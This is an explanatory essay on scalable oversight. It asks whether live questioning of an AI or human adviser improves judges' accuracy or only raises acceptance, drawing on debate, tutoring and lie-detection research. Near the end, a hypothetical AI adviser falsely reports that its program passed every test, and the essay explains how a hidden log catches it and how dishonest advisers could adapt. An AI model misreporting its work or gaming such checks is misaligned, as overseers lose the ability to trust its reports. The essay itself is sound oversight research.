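# Does live back-and-forth help human judges find the truth, or mainly persuade them?

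## How to tell helping from persuading

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot fully check themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, in which the AI may be better than its human supervisors at most of what the task requires. Patients and jurors have long had to make a similar judgment when deciding whether to believe someone who knows more than they do.

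*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) sets up a small version of this problem. A person sees a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but never sees the story. A language model that has the full text argues for one of the answers, and the person has to accept or reject it. She could just read the model's argument, or she could also ask the model where in the story something happens and what supports the other answer. Her questions may clear up a misunderstanding that a fixed text would have left in place if the model is arguing for the right answer, but if it is arguing for the wrong one, each question also reveals a weak spot that the model can patch.

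The *judge* is the person who must decide, and the *adviser* is the person or AI that argues to her, who may be honest, mistaken or dishonest. Psychologists have long studied such pairs as the Judge-Advisor System, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that these studies mostly used human advisers who gave only a number or a choice between options. In a *live exchange*, the judge can ask or object and the adviser replies to what she said. A *static explanation* is a text or transcript that she reads but cannot influence. Some protocols give the judge one adviser (consultancy), and others give her two who argue for opposing answers (debate).

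### Two acceptance rates

Let t be the share of true answers that judges accept when an adviser argues for them, and f the share of false answers that they accept. Let p be the share of cases in which the adviser is right. A judge can be correct in two ways, by accepting a true answer or by rejecting a false one, so

accuracy = p·t + (1 − p)(1 − f).

Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine published the formula in 2001, in research on lie detection, to account for people's tendency to believe what they hear. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, in which people correctly judged 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. In the notation above, t is 0.61 and f is 0.53. With equal numbers of truths and lies, accuracy is 54%. If nine statements in ten are honest, the same judges reach almost 60%, though they are no better at spotting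 lies. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, by Levine, Clare and colleagues, reports three experiments in which accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, as the formula predicts, both for judges who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched.

To take the adviser's track record out of the score, set p to one half. The result is *balanced accuracy*:

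balanced accuracy = (1 + t − f) / 2.

A helpful exchange has to widen the difference t − f, called the *truth advantage*. A judge who accepts everything has t = f = 1 and scores 50%, no better than chance. Khan and colleagues scored their single-adviser protocol this way. They ran it with the model arguing for the right side and for the wrong side, then averaged the results.

### When more persuasion pays

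In a made-up example, judges who read a static text accept 60% of true answers and 30% of false ones. Judges who hold a live exchange with the same adviser accept 80% of true answers and 60% of false ones. The exchange raises acceptance of true answers by 20 percentage points and of false answers by 30, so balanced accuracy falls from (1 + 0.60 − 0.30)/2 = 65% to (1 + 0.80 − 0.60)/2 = 60%.

That does not yet settle whether to allow the exchange, because advisers are rarely right exactly half the time. Write t0 and f0 for the rates with the text, t1 and f1 for the rates with the exchange. Moving from text to exchange gains p(t1 − t0) in true answers that judges would otherwise have turned down, and costs (1 − p)(f1 − f0) in false answers that they would otherwise have caught. Gain and cost are equal when

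p(t1 − t0) = (1 − p)(f1 − f0),

and solving for p gives the break-even point,

p* = (f1 − f0) / [(t1 − t0) + (f1 − f0)].

With the invented figures, p* = 0.30 / (0.20 + 0.30) = 0.60, so the exchange raises accuracy only if the adviser is right in more than 60% of cases.

| Adviser is right in | Accuracy with static text | Accuracy with live exchange | Accuracy if the judge accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
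| 30% of cases | 67% | 52% | 30% |
| 50% | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 64% | 64% | 60% |
| 65% | 63.5% | 66% | 65% |
| 90% | 61% | 76% | 90% |

With an adviser who is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepted every answer unread would score 90%. The live exchange scores 76%, which is lower, though still a large improvement on 61%. In this example, blind acceptance overtakes the live exchange once the adviser is right in two thirds of cases, so the exchange is the best of the three options only when the adviser is right between 60% and about 67% of the time. Above that range, the judge's extra accuracy comes from the adviser's reliability, and she would gain more by accepting every answer.

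The threshold also weights both kinds of error equally. If accepting a false answer does five times the harm of rejecting a true one, the right-hand side of the equation grows fivefold and the break-even point rises from 60% to 88%. An overseer also may not know p, and a dishonest adviser can choose the cases in which to mislead, so there is good reason to look at balanced accuracy first.

A pattern close to the invented one appears in real data, though so far only for written explanations and AI judges. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI models to accept or reject answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible justification. On average, the justification raised acceptance of right answers from 76.7% to 87.4%, and of wrong answers from 57.6% to 70.3%. At those rates, justifications improve overall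 accuracy only if more than about 54% of the answers are right. Overall accuracy in the study fell by less than two points, a figure that doesn't reveal the drop of almost 13 points in the detection of wrong answers. Cai and colleagues also used signal detection theory, which separates how readily a judge accepts answers from how well it can tell right ones from wrong ones. The judges had become clearly more willing to accept answers, but their ability to tell the two kinds apart had not clearly changed.

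*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the rate at which human judges followed right AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which they overrode wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The authors warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because the effect on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Showing a wider truth advantage requires testing the difference between the two changes, and it is not enough that the rise in following right advice was significant while the rise in following wrong advice was not.

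### Why half an experiment is not enough

Many persuasion experiments measure how much people's ratings of a belief change from before a conversation to after it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a conversation can move belief away from the truth as well as towards it. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. If the researchers had only tested arguments against the theories, they would have had good evidence that talking to an AI draws people towards the truth.

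An experiment in which the adviser is always honest has the same gap. Because p is 1, the formula reduces to accuracy = t, and anything that makes judges more compliant counts as an improvement. In the invented example, such an experiment would show accuracy rising from 60% to 80% but would miss the harm, which occurs on the false answers.

Testing only false answers misleads in the other direction, by making conversation look purely harmful. Jones and colleagues compared a conversation with an AI adviser to a one-line hint that only named an answer. In the final round of their third experiment, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer, and it misled 42% of participants in conversation and 17% with the hint. But in the earlier rounds, participants who received no feedback accepted true answers 81% of the time in conversation and 25% with the hint, and accepted false answers 48% and 32%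 of the time, respectively. Balanced accuracy was therefore about 66% for the conversation and 46% for the hint. This comparison is exploratory and covers only questions on which the adviser contradicted the participant's first answer, so it is not strong evidence that conversation helps, but it does show that measuring both rates can change the conclusion.

Acceptance is all or nothing, but judges can be more or less confident in their answers. *Calibration* is how well their confidence matches their accuracy: of the judgements a person makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Khan and colleagues scored confidence ratings with the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and one given with 60% confidence scores 0.36. Calibration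 matters to an overseer because she can send doubtful judgements for a second look, which only works if she is less confident when she is wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, a conversation about the question participants felt least certain about raised their average confidence from 21 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

### What else changes when the judge can talk

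Even an experiment that measures both t and f may not isolate the live exchange. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), people decided on ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some could look up explanations of the advice on a dashboard, and others could ask a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4. Final accuracy was 65% with the dashboard and 63% with the chat, and people agreed with the AI in 86% and 89% of decisions. Because each decision had only two options, these averages determine the acceptance rates. People accepted roughly 86% of the right advice and 85% of the wrong advice with the dashboard, and roughly 87% and 93% with the chat. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. A more direct measure is how often people who had been right on their own kept their answer when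 the AI was wrong. They did so 29% of the time with the dashboard and 11% with the chat, a significant difference.

The conversation may have made people in the chat group less independent, but so could two other differences. They spent 62 minutes on the study on average, against 34 in the dashboard group, and they read fluent text that GPT-4 had written for them.

Four things commonly change along with interactivity:

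- *Amount of content.* A conversation usually contains more argument than the text it competes with. The hint in the experiment by Jones and colleagues gave no reasons at all, so the comparison mixes talking with being given reasons. Khan and colleagues dealt with this by capping every transcript at 900 words. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, varied length on purpose: they roughly halved an AI's side of a debunking dialogue, from 1,226 words to 588, and saw no detectable loss of effect, though their sample could have revealed only a large one.
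- *Time spent.* A judge who spends longer on a question may think harder about it, or tire and give in.
- *Tailoring.* Replies in a conversation address this judge's doubts. A static text can do that too if the adviser knows the doubts beforehand, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand included a condition with a single message that the AI wrote in answer to each participant's stated reasons.
- *An opponent.* Where a second adviser joins in, the judge hears objections she might never have thought of. Any benefit may come from the objections and have little to do with her own chance to speak.

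Researchers on learning separate such factors with a *yoked control*, which pairs participants. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* describes the standard form: one member of each pair receives help that adapts to her needs, and her partner receives the same help whether or not it suits him. For the present question, one judge holds the live exchange and decides, and a second judge decides after reading the transcript. The second judge sees the same words and objections, including any from an opponent, and the experimenter can hold him to the same number of minutes, but he cannot take part in the exchange.

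*Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface* sets out the logic for interpreting this result in motor skills. If the yoked partner does as well as the active one, the material made the difference; if the active one does better, having control did. With judges, the active one may also do worse. In the invented example, suppose that people who read the transcripts accept 70% of true answers and 35% of false ones. Their balanced accuracy is 67.5%, compared with 65% for the static text and 60% for the judges who did the talking. The questions would then have drawn out useful material, but taking part would have lowered accuracy by more than the material raised it. An overseer with that result should let one person ask and another decide.

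Yoking leaves some ambiguity. The transcript answers the first judge's doubts rather than the second's, so a gap between them may reflect personal fit as much as participation. The gap shrinks if they happen to share the same doubts. *Control over sampling boosts numerical evidence processing in human decisions from experience* avoided the problem of fit in an experiment on decisions from sampled numbers by showing some participants replays of their own earlier samples, which none of them reported noticing. A judge would recognise her own conversation at once, so experiments with arguments cannot fully separate fit from participation.

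## Tutoring: whether dialogue teaches more than reading

Live exchange should do best when the adviser is honest and knows the answer. A competent tutor meets both conditions, and researchers have compared students who talk to a tutor with students who read for decades. They usually measure success with a test the student takes alone. Since the tutor teaches nothing false, these experiments provide evidence only about the acceptance rate for true answers, t in the accuracy formula.

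### What a tutor can add to a text

VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007), in *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?*, give the example of a student who wants to know why the heart goes "lub, dub". A text might begin with the fact that the heart has four chambers. A tutor asks how many chambers it has, and the student replies, "What's a chamber?" The tutor now knows that the text would have failed in its first sentence, and explains that a chamber is a muscular bag that collects blood and squeezes it out. The student then tries the word "ventricycle", and the tutor corrects it.

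The student's replies have revealed a gap and a mistake. The tutor corrects the mistake at once, so she doesn't build on it, and fits the next explanation to what she has just said. She also has to give part of the explanation herself, which keeps her attention on it and shows her which steps she can't explain. A workbook with exercises and model answers can also make her explain things and give her some feedback, but only a partner who listens can discover an unexpected misunderstanding and respond to it.

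VanLehn reports in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* that tutors usually know which correct ideas a student lacks, but seldom know which false ones she holds and rarely ask questions that would reveal them. Even when researchers gave tutors detailed information about a student's misconceptions, the tutors typically taught no differently and no better. Students don't make up for this by asking questions themselves. In 28 hours of typed tutoring, medical students took the initiative only 146 times, and more than a third of those were just to check that they were right or had understood the tutor, which leaves about three substantial questions an hour. A judge who relies on her own questions to expose a weak argument would have to ask far more than these students did.

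Tutors are much better at noticing errors. In one study that VanLehn cites, they followed up on 95% of the mistakes that students didn't immediately catch themselves.

### The same content as dialogue and as text

In their 2007 paper, VanLehn and colleagues report seven experiments on what they call the interaction hypothesis, the idea that students learn more from one-to-one dialogue than from less interactive teaching of the same content. In earlier studies, tutored students usually learned more than students who only read or listened, but usually about as much as students who also answered questions or solved problems.

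The students worked on physics problems that need reasoning but little calculation. In one problem, a light car and a massive truck collide head-on, and students had to say which vehicle experiences the greater force and which undergoes the greater change in motion. (The forces are equal, and the car's motion changes more because its mass is smaller.) Every student first answered in a short essay. Some then discussed its flaws with a human tutor or with one of two computer tutors, while others read a series of short lessons and revised their essays. Everyone finished by studying a model answer.

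To match the content of the reading to the tutoring, the researchers took the longest dialogue one of the computer tutors could hold about each problem and rewrote it as prose. Where the tutor would have asked for the direction of gravity on a pumpkin, the text stated that gravity acts downwards. The text therefore explained every mistake the designers had anticipated, including those a reader had not made.

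In the first experiment, the students had already studied the topic in college physics. All four groups improved by about the same amount. With starting scores taken into account, the readers got 79% of the multiple-choice questions right, the students with a human tutor 77%, and the two computer-tutored groups 78% and 76%. The readers needed about an hour. Students with a human tutor worked for two hours, not counting time spent waiting for the tutor to type, and those with a computer tutor worked for nearly three.

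With 86 students across four groups, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference of about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average student above 84% of the comparison group. A follow-up added a test one week later and harder questions about applying the ideas to new situations. No single measure showed a reliable difference between the computer tutor and the text, but students scored higher with the tutor on 14 of the 17, so dialogue may have had a small benefit.

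Students who had never taken college physics learned clearly more from dialogue than from reading the same material. On the same kind of adjusted score, readers reached 57%, students who typed to a human tutor reached 66% (0.80 standard deviations above readers), and students who spoke to one reached 74% (1.64 above). In another experiment with novices and a shorter version of the material, only those who started with below-average scores learned more from a human tutor than from the text. That comparison involved just 20 students.

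The researchers then rewrote the material for novices and taught them the prerequisites first. The advantage largely disappeared. Students who used one computer tutor scored higher than those who read the text on one of three tests, and the other comparisons showed no reliable difference. Even students who read the text without writing any essays did as well as the rest.

| Students | What the readers received | Result |
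|---|---|---|
| With college physics | Matched text at their level | Dialogue and text tied |
| Novices | Matched text for students with college physics | Dialogue won in one experiment, and among the weaker half in another |
| Novices | Matched text for novices | Dialogue and text tied on nearly every measure |
| With college physics | Textbook passages and no questions to answer | Dialogue won by 1.02 standard deviations |

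The measured benefit of dialogue depends heavily on what it is compared with. Students who read the textbook learned no more than students who received no teaching. The textbook passages introduced principles but gave less practice in applying them, and the readers wrote nothing. If the researchers had run only this comparison, they would have found a very large benefit from dialogue.

VanLehn and colleagues offer several explanations for why tutors helped when the text was too hard. The tutors may have supplied knowledge that the text took for granted, such as analysing horizontal and vertical motion separately. Readers may have skipped steps that a tutor would have made them work through. Students may also learn more from a failed attempt and a correction than from reading the correct statement. Tutoring and reading tied after the prerequisite lessons, which fits the idea that missing content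 mattered, but those final experiments used only computer tutors, so they can't show that a human tutor would have tied as well.

Time may also explain the benefit of spoken tutoring. Novices who spoke to a tutor spent 167 minutes on average, and readers spent 85. The authors argue that time cannot be the cause because their test found no significant difference between the two groups, but an average nearly twice as long is hard to dismiss.

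A few studies in their review used something close to a yoked control. Craig and colleagues had some students work with a computer tutor and paired each of them with another student who watched a video of the session. The tutored students learned more in two experiments, but the watchers learned just as much in two later ones. The researchers also turned the tutor's material into a lecture with deep questions inserted, and students who listened to it learned more than those who had been tutored. The questions may have added content, but the listeners benefited without asking or answering any of them.

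### The interaction plateau

Computer tutors differ in how closely they follow a student's work. An answer-based tutor comments only on the final answer, and a step-based tutor on each step of the solution. A substep-based tutor can also discuss the reasoning behind a step. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, presents the comparisons from his 2011 review, with each kind of tutoring set against no tutoring:

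| Kind of tutoring | Average gain in standard deviations | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 0.31 | 165 |
| Step-based | 0.76 | 28 |
| Substep-based | 0.40 | 26 |
| Human | 0.79 | 10 |

VanLehn proposes an *interaction plateau*, in which learning improves as tutors respond in finer detail, up to step-based feedback, and then levels off. Many people had expected it to keep rising. The low figure for substep-based tutoring does not show that learning falls, because it comes from a different set of experiments. In 11 direct comparisons, substep-based tutors beat step-based ones by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, but none of the comparisons found a reliable difference. Human tutors beat step-based programs by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the advantage was reliable in three of ten comparisons. Human conversation may therefore improve on step-by-step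 feedback, but by far less than step-by-step feedback improves on no tutoring. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, a reference page on the hypothesis, treats the experiment with novices and overly difficult material as an exception.

These gains are well below the most famous estimate. As Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* recounts, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom wrote in 1984 that tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 98% of the comparison group. *Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001) points out that tutors in such comparisons could stay on a topic until the student had mastered it, while classroom teachers could not. Without that difference, Bloom's figure falls to about one standard deviation. The two estimates also don't measure quite the same thing, because Bloom compared tutoring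 with a class of 30, while the 2011 review compared it with no tutoring.

The plateau suggests that a judge who breaks an argument into steps and gets a response on each may gain most of what a free conversation would give her. The step-based programs could respond to each step because experts had solved the problems in advance. On a question nobody has solved, the feedback is only as reliable as the adviser who gives it.

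### Tutors who stopped explaining

Chi and colleagues asked whether students learn from what tutors tell them or from what they work out for themselves. Eleven tutors each taught an eighth-grade student about the circulatory system from a text of 86 sentences. At first, the tutors taught as they liked. On average, tutors made 621 statements per session and students made 206. More than half of the tutors' statements were explanations. Few of these answered a question, since students asked only 14 per session. For about a third of the sentences in the text, the tutor began explaining before the student had said anything.

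A week later the same tutors taught different students, but this time they were told to hold back explanations and feedback and to use prompts such as "What do you think?" The tutors' explanations fell from 327 statements per session to 7. These students made 375 statements, and the sessions still lasted about 1.8 hours.

The students learned about as much as those in the ordinary sessions. On the four types of test question, from easiest to hardest, they scored 65%, 46%, 33% and 41%, compared with 64%, 45%, 35% and 31%. None of the differences was significant, but with 11 students in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real one. It also had no group that only read. In a 1994 experiment with a nearly identical text, however, prompted students outscored students who read it twice by 0.37 standard deviations, so prompting probably adds something to reading.

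In the ordinary sessions, some tutors gave away answers to questions that later appeared on the test. Students who heard these answers earned 75% of the points on those questions, compared with 44% for students whom the same tutors had only prompted. The two groups did about equally well overall, so the prompted students must have done better on the other questions. Being told an answer helped students repeat it, but seems to have helped them less with questions they had to work out themselves.

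Prompting also demanded more of the students. Better readers learned more from it, and the correlation between reading ability and learning ranged from 0.65 to 0.86 across the four types of question. In the ordinary sessions, reading ability made no clear difference. A judge who can't follow the source material may likewise learn little from an adviser who only asks her what she thinks.

### Feeling that one understands

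Tutors often end an explanation by asking whether the student understood it. The answer is a poor guide, because weak learners tend to think they did. In a study VanLehn describes, students who learned a lot reported a problem in 45% of their comments on their own understanding, compared with 15% for students who learned little.

Chi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ordinary tutoring sessions. Students who commented on their own understanding without being asked did better on the three harder types of question, with correlations of about 0.8. Their answers to the tutor's "Are you following?" did not predict learning. These figures are rough because there were so few students, but they give an overseer reason to distrust a judge's report that the conversation made everything clear. A better check is to have the judge solve a related problem without the adviser.

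### Better answers with an AI, but no better judgement without it

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, ran such a check over a month. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants saw four news headlines with images and judged each one real or fake. They discussed each item with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. Then they judged new items alone. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with web search, and its instructions drew on earlier work in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. It tried to persuade participants who were wrong and reinforced the view of those who were right.

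Among the 67 people who completed the study, accuracy on the discussed items rose by about 21 percentage points. When participants' first answer was wrong, they dropped it in 81% of conversations, and when it was right, they kept it in 99%. But their skill at judging news did not improve. Between the first and last sessions, accuracy before the chatbot appeared fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance, and accuracy on the new items that followed the conversations fell by 15.3 points, which was statistically significant. Participants became worse at spotting fake news, while their accuracy on real news held steady.

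The authors suspect that people came to depend on the AI or were tired after using it. The study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so boredom or harder items in later sessions could also have contributed. The study is good evidence that the conversations built no lasting skill, and weaker evidence that they did harm.

How the chatbot talked may have mattered. In an exploratory analysis of fake items, more guiding questions from the chatbot correlated with higher accuracy before the AI's help, and giving away the answer at the start correlated with lower accuracy. During the conversation, however, guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy. These are only correlations, but they fit the results from human tutoring. An adviser who states the answer may help most with the current case and least with the next one.

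### When the tutor may be wrong

Rani and colleagues tested their chatbot on 55 news items beforehand and removed the six it misjudged. That made it close to an ideal tutor, so its effect looked purely beneficial when people dropped 81% of their wrong answers. The study can't show how many people would have abandoned a right answer if the chatbot had argued against it.

Every advantage of a tutor could also help a dishonest adviser. Once the judge has revealed what she misunderstands, the adviser knows which false claim she is likely to believe. He can also use feedback on each step to lead her away from correct reasoning. The students who repeated 75% of the answers their tutors gave away would presumably have repeated many false answers too.

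In the physics experiments, dialogue helped most when students could not follow the text on their own, and those students were also the least able to notice a tutor's mistakes. Someone overseeing a more capable AI is in much the same position, so she is probably most likely to accept a false answer in the same cases where she has the most to gain from a conversation.

Some of what a tutor teaches can protect the student from bad advice later. A student who understands that colliding vehicles exert equal forces on each other can reject the claim that a truck exerts more force on a car than the car exerts on it, whoever makes that claim. This protection depends on whether she can apply the principle without the adviser, and on whether someone else knows the right answers to the problems used to test her.

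Prompts such as "What do you think?" also seem fairly safe, because they contain no claim about the answer, but they should come from a fixed list that the adviser cannot change. The tutors in the study by Chi and colleagues had a list of such prompts and still added content of their own about 73% of the time. One asked, "And what would you expect to be passed back and forth?", which implies that something is passed back and forth. An adviser defending a false answer could use questions like that to steer a judge without stating anything false.

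## Interrogation: questioning someone who may be lying

Unlike a tutor, a suspect in an interrogation may want the questioner to reach the wrong answer. The usual baseline for how well people tell lies from truths comes from Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006). Its 24,483 judges, who had no special aids or training, judged statements as they heard them and were right 54% of the time, a truth advantage of only 8 percentage points (54% right minus 46% wrong).

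*Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005) found that police officers were no better at detecting lies when they asked the questions than when they watched a colleague ask them. The study tested 30 criminal investigators who had been police officers for almost 22 years on average. Each interrogated a student who had or had not taken part in a mock drug deal, with no limits on what they could ask, and watched a colleague's interrogation on video. The officers were right 56.7% of the time (17 of 30 judgements) in both roles. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from asking, but earlier experiments with students had also found that people who only watch do at least as well as people who ask.

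Interviewers also tend to be trusting. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, each of 22 interviewers questioned roughly four suspects. They believed 71% of the truthful suspects and 60% of the liars, which gives a balanced accuracy of 55%.

### Why questioning makes a speaker more believable

In *The Effect of Probing on Deceivers and Truthtellers*, Buller, Comstock and colleagues (1989) ran 148 short interviews between students. In each interview, one student had filled in a personality questionnaire and had secret instructions to report the answers honestly or to lie about all of them. The interviewer, who did not know that anyone might lie, read out the questions and asked only whether the other student had answered "true" or "false". After a minute, half of the interviewers began to ask why, and kept asking until they understood the reason.

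Interviewers who asked follow-up questions rated their partners as more honest, with an average score of 11.25 against 10.19 for those who did not, but they were no better at telling liars from honest partners. Levine and McCornack (2001), in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*, call this the *probing effect*, in which questioning a speaker makes people believe the speaker more, whether or not the speaker is telling the truth. The correlation between questioning and belief was 0.22 in this experiment and 0.57 in a later one.

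The design leaves some doubt about the cause. Partners who faced follow-up questions talked for roughly seven to nine seconds in every fifteen, and the others for about one, so the interviewers who asked follow-up questions also heard far more content. When the experimenters finally told interviewers that some partners might have lied and asked them for a plain verdict, the follow-up questions made no detectable difference. A warning may therefore weaken the effect, although Levine and McCornack cite an experiment in which interviewers who were already suspicious still showed it.

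Speakers' observed behaviour mostly doesn't fit the explanation that many researchers gave for the effect. They thought that a follow-up question signals suspicion, and that the speaker notices, takes more care to look honest, and fools the judge. But in the study by Buller and colleagues, speakers paused more and made more speech errors when questioned, which people usually take as signs of lying. Levine and McCornack counted nine changes in behaviour across earlier studies, and six of them should have made the speaker look less honest.

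The researchers then kept the speakers' behaviour the same and varied only the interviewer's part. They filmed students explaining their answers to an attitude questionnaire, some truthfully and some not, while an interviewer asked each of them to say a little more. They edited eight of these interviews, in half of which the student lied, into four versions. The interviewer's request was neutral in one version, friendly in another ("that sounds reasonable") and hostile in a third ("I don't think you really circled that"). The fourth left the request out, so the answer ran straight into the elaboration. Each of 337 viewers saw one version. Viewers who heard a request judged the speakers more honest than viewers who heard none, although the speakers' answers came from the same recordings.

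This result rules out the speaker's behaviour as a necessary cause of the effect. Levine and McCornack also considered whether questioning makes judges more confident in their own judgement and therefore more trusting, but their data did not support that. They favour the explanation that people use a mental shortcut, treating an answer as more believable because somebody has questioned it. Of two further experiments on the shortcut, one with 136 people gave ambiguous results and one with 143 gave results consistent with it. The evidence for the shortcut is therefore weaker than the evidence that the speaker's behaviour is not necessary.

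The viewers had asked nothing themselves, so letting one person question an adviser and another decide, as the yoked design might suggest, would not remove the effect if the second person can see the questions. Probing seems to raise both t and f, the rates at which judges accept true and false statements. If it raises them equally, it improves accuracy whenever the speaker is honest more than half the time, without making the judge any better at catching lies.

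### Holding back a fact

Police often give a suspect useful information at the start. In a study of 182 American interrogations that Hartwig describes, the interrogator typically began by presenting the evidence. A guilty suspect then knows which facts his story has to fit. Hartwig and her colleagues developed a technique that reverses the order, called *strategic use of evidence*:

1. Before the interview, the questioner looks through the case file for facts that could incriminate the suspect and plans questions about them.
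2. She asks the suspect for an account in his own words and mentions none of the evidence.
3. She asks specific questions about the facts without revealing that she has them. If a witness saw the suspect's car near the scene, she asks whether he owns a car, what it looks like, whether he used it that day and where he drove.
4. At the end she discloses the evidence and compares it with what he said.

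The technique relies on innocent and guilty suspects mentioning different things. Innocent suspects tend to assume the truth will come out, so they have little reason to hide that they were near the scene. Guilty suspects tend to avoid such details, or deny them if they think nobody knows.

Hartwig's team first varied only when the interviewer disclosed the evidence. Some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop, and others visited the same shop on an errand that required them to touch the briefcase. The fingerprints and witness statements were therefore genuine for both groups and could not by themselves show who was guilty. Observers who watched the interviews were right 61.7% of the time when the interviewer disclosed the evidence at the end, and 42.9% of the time when the interviewer disclosed it at the beginning.

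The next experiment used the full technique. Eighty-two police trainees each interrogated one student after a similar mock theft. Half of the trainees first had about three hours of training. The trained group believed 17 of 20 truthful suspects and 3 of 21 liars. The untrained group believed 12 of 21 truthful suspects and 9 of 20 liars. Overall accuracy was 85.4% with training and 56.1% without.

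All the trainees had read the case file, so the trained and untrained groups had the same facts about the crime. The training taught interrogators to ask about the evidence without revealing it, and liars questioned this way contradicted the evidence more often. It also taught interrogators how to use those contradictions. Trained interrogators were more likely to judge a suspect a liar the more he contradicted the evidence, while untrained interrogators' judgments were not significantly related to the contradictions.

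Truthful suspects also benefited, with t rising 28 points while f fell 31. Many other methods of catching lies make judges more sceptical of everyone.

With 41 judgements in each group, the true benefit could be much smaller or larger than 29 points. The suspects were also students facing a technique they had presumably never heard of. A liar who expects hidden evidence can admit to any innocent act the evidence might reveal, as the liars in the early-disclosure interviews did once they had heard the evidence. *How to actually catch a liar, according to the new science of lie detection* (BBC Science Focus) describes a newer version by Luke and Granhag, in which the questioner reveals the evidence piece by piece and watches whether the suspect changes his story to fit each piece.

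An overseer can use the same method on an AI adviser. Suppose an AI reports that a program it wrote has passed every test. The overseer has a log, which the AI cannot see, showing that the tests last ran at 14:10 and that the AI last changed the program at 14:32. Without revealing the log, she asks how the AI checked the program, when it last ran the tests and whether it changed anything afterwards. An honest adviser should mention the late change, while a dishonest one may say it tested the final version, which the log contradicts. If she showed it the log first, a dishonest adviser could reply that the late change affected only a comment.

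Suppose, with invented figures, that honest advisers contradict the log 10% of the time by mistake and dishonest ones contradict it 60% of the time. An overseer who accepts a report only if the answers match the log will accept 90% of reports from honest advisers (t = 0.90) and 40% from dishonest ones (f = 0.40), so her balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.90 − 0.40)/2 = 75%. If dishonest advisers learn to expect the log and contradict it only 15% of the time, f rises to 0.85 and balanced accuracy falls to 52.5%. She would then need new facts they do not anticipate, much as the mathematical guarantees from repeated questioning depend on questions the adviser cannot predict.

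### Experts who draw out useful answers

A questioner can also do well without a file of evidence if she knows what to ask. In a small test reported in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information Rather than Passive Behavioral Observation* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), an expert conducted 33 interviews and judged every one correctly. The 136 students who then watched the tapes were right 79.1% of the time.

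The students scored far above the usual 54% without asking any questions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the answers the expert's questions drew out, which anyone could hear. This matches the tutoring experiments in which students learned as much from watching a session as from taking part. The expert's own score is harder to generalise from. Even if the interviews were a fair sample, 33 correct judgements in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%, and other experts may be worse.

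Vrij and colleagues argued in 2015 that the perfect score was an artefact of the method. In *Accurate expert deception detection*, Levine and Blair (2018) replied that such accuracy is possible when the answers contain diagnostic information and the interrogator may ask for an honest confession. They added that investigators outside the laboratory often work under these conditions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detecting a lie. An interrogator who gets a confession has found the truth, but has not shown that she could tell a false denial from a true one.

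In an earlier experiment, published in 2013, Levine found that judges were right 72% of the time. Accuracy was still 70% when he left out the confessions, but fell to 62% when he also adjusted for the share of honest speakers. The mix of honest and dishonest speakers therefore explained more of the high accuracy than the confessions did.

The content of the questions can also make judges worse. In *Deception detection and question effects*, Levine (2023) repeated earlier work with 81 South Korean students, who watched interviews with Americans in English. The students were right only about 30% of the time after some types of question, which is worse than chance, and as much as 65% of the time after others. If half of the speakers were honest, 30% accuracy means that the students believed lies 40 percentage points more often than truths. The better questions drew on the context of the event,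 while the harmful ones produced answers that made honest people look dishonest. Because the students were judging in a foreign language, they may have relied more on how the speakers behaved than on what they said.

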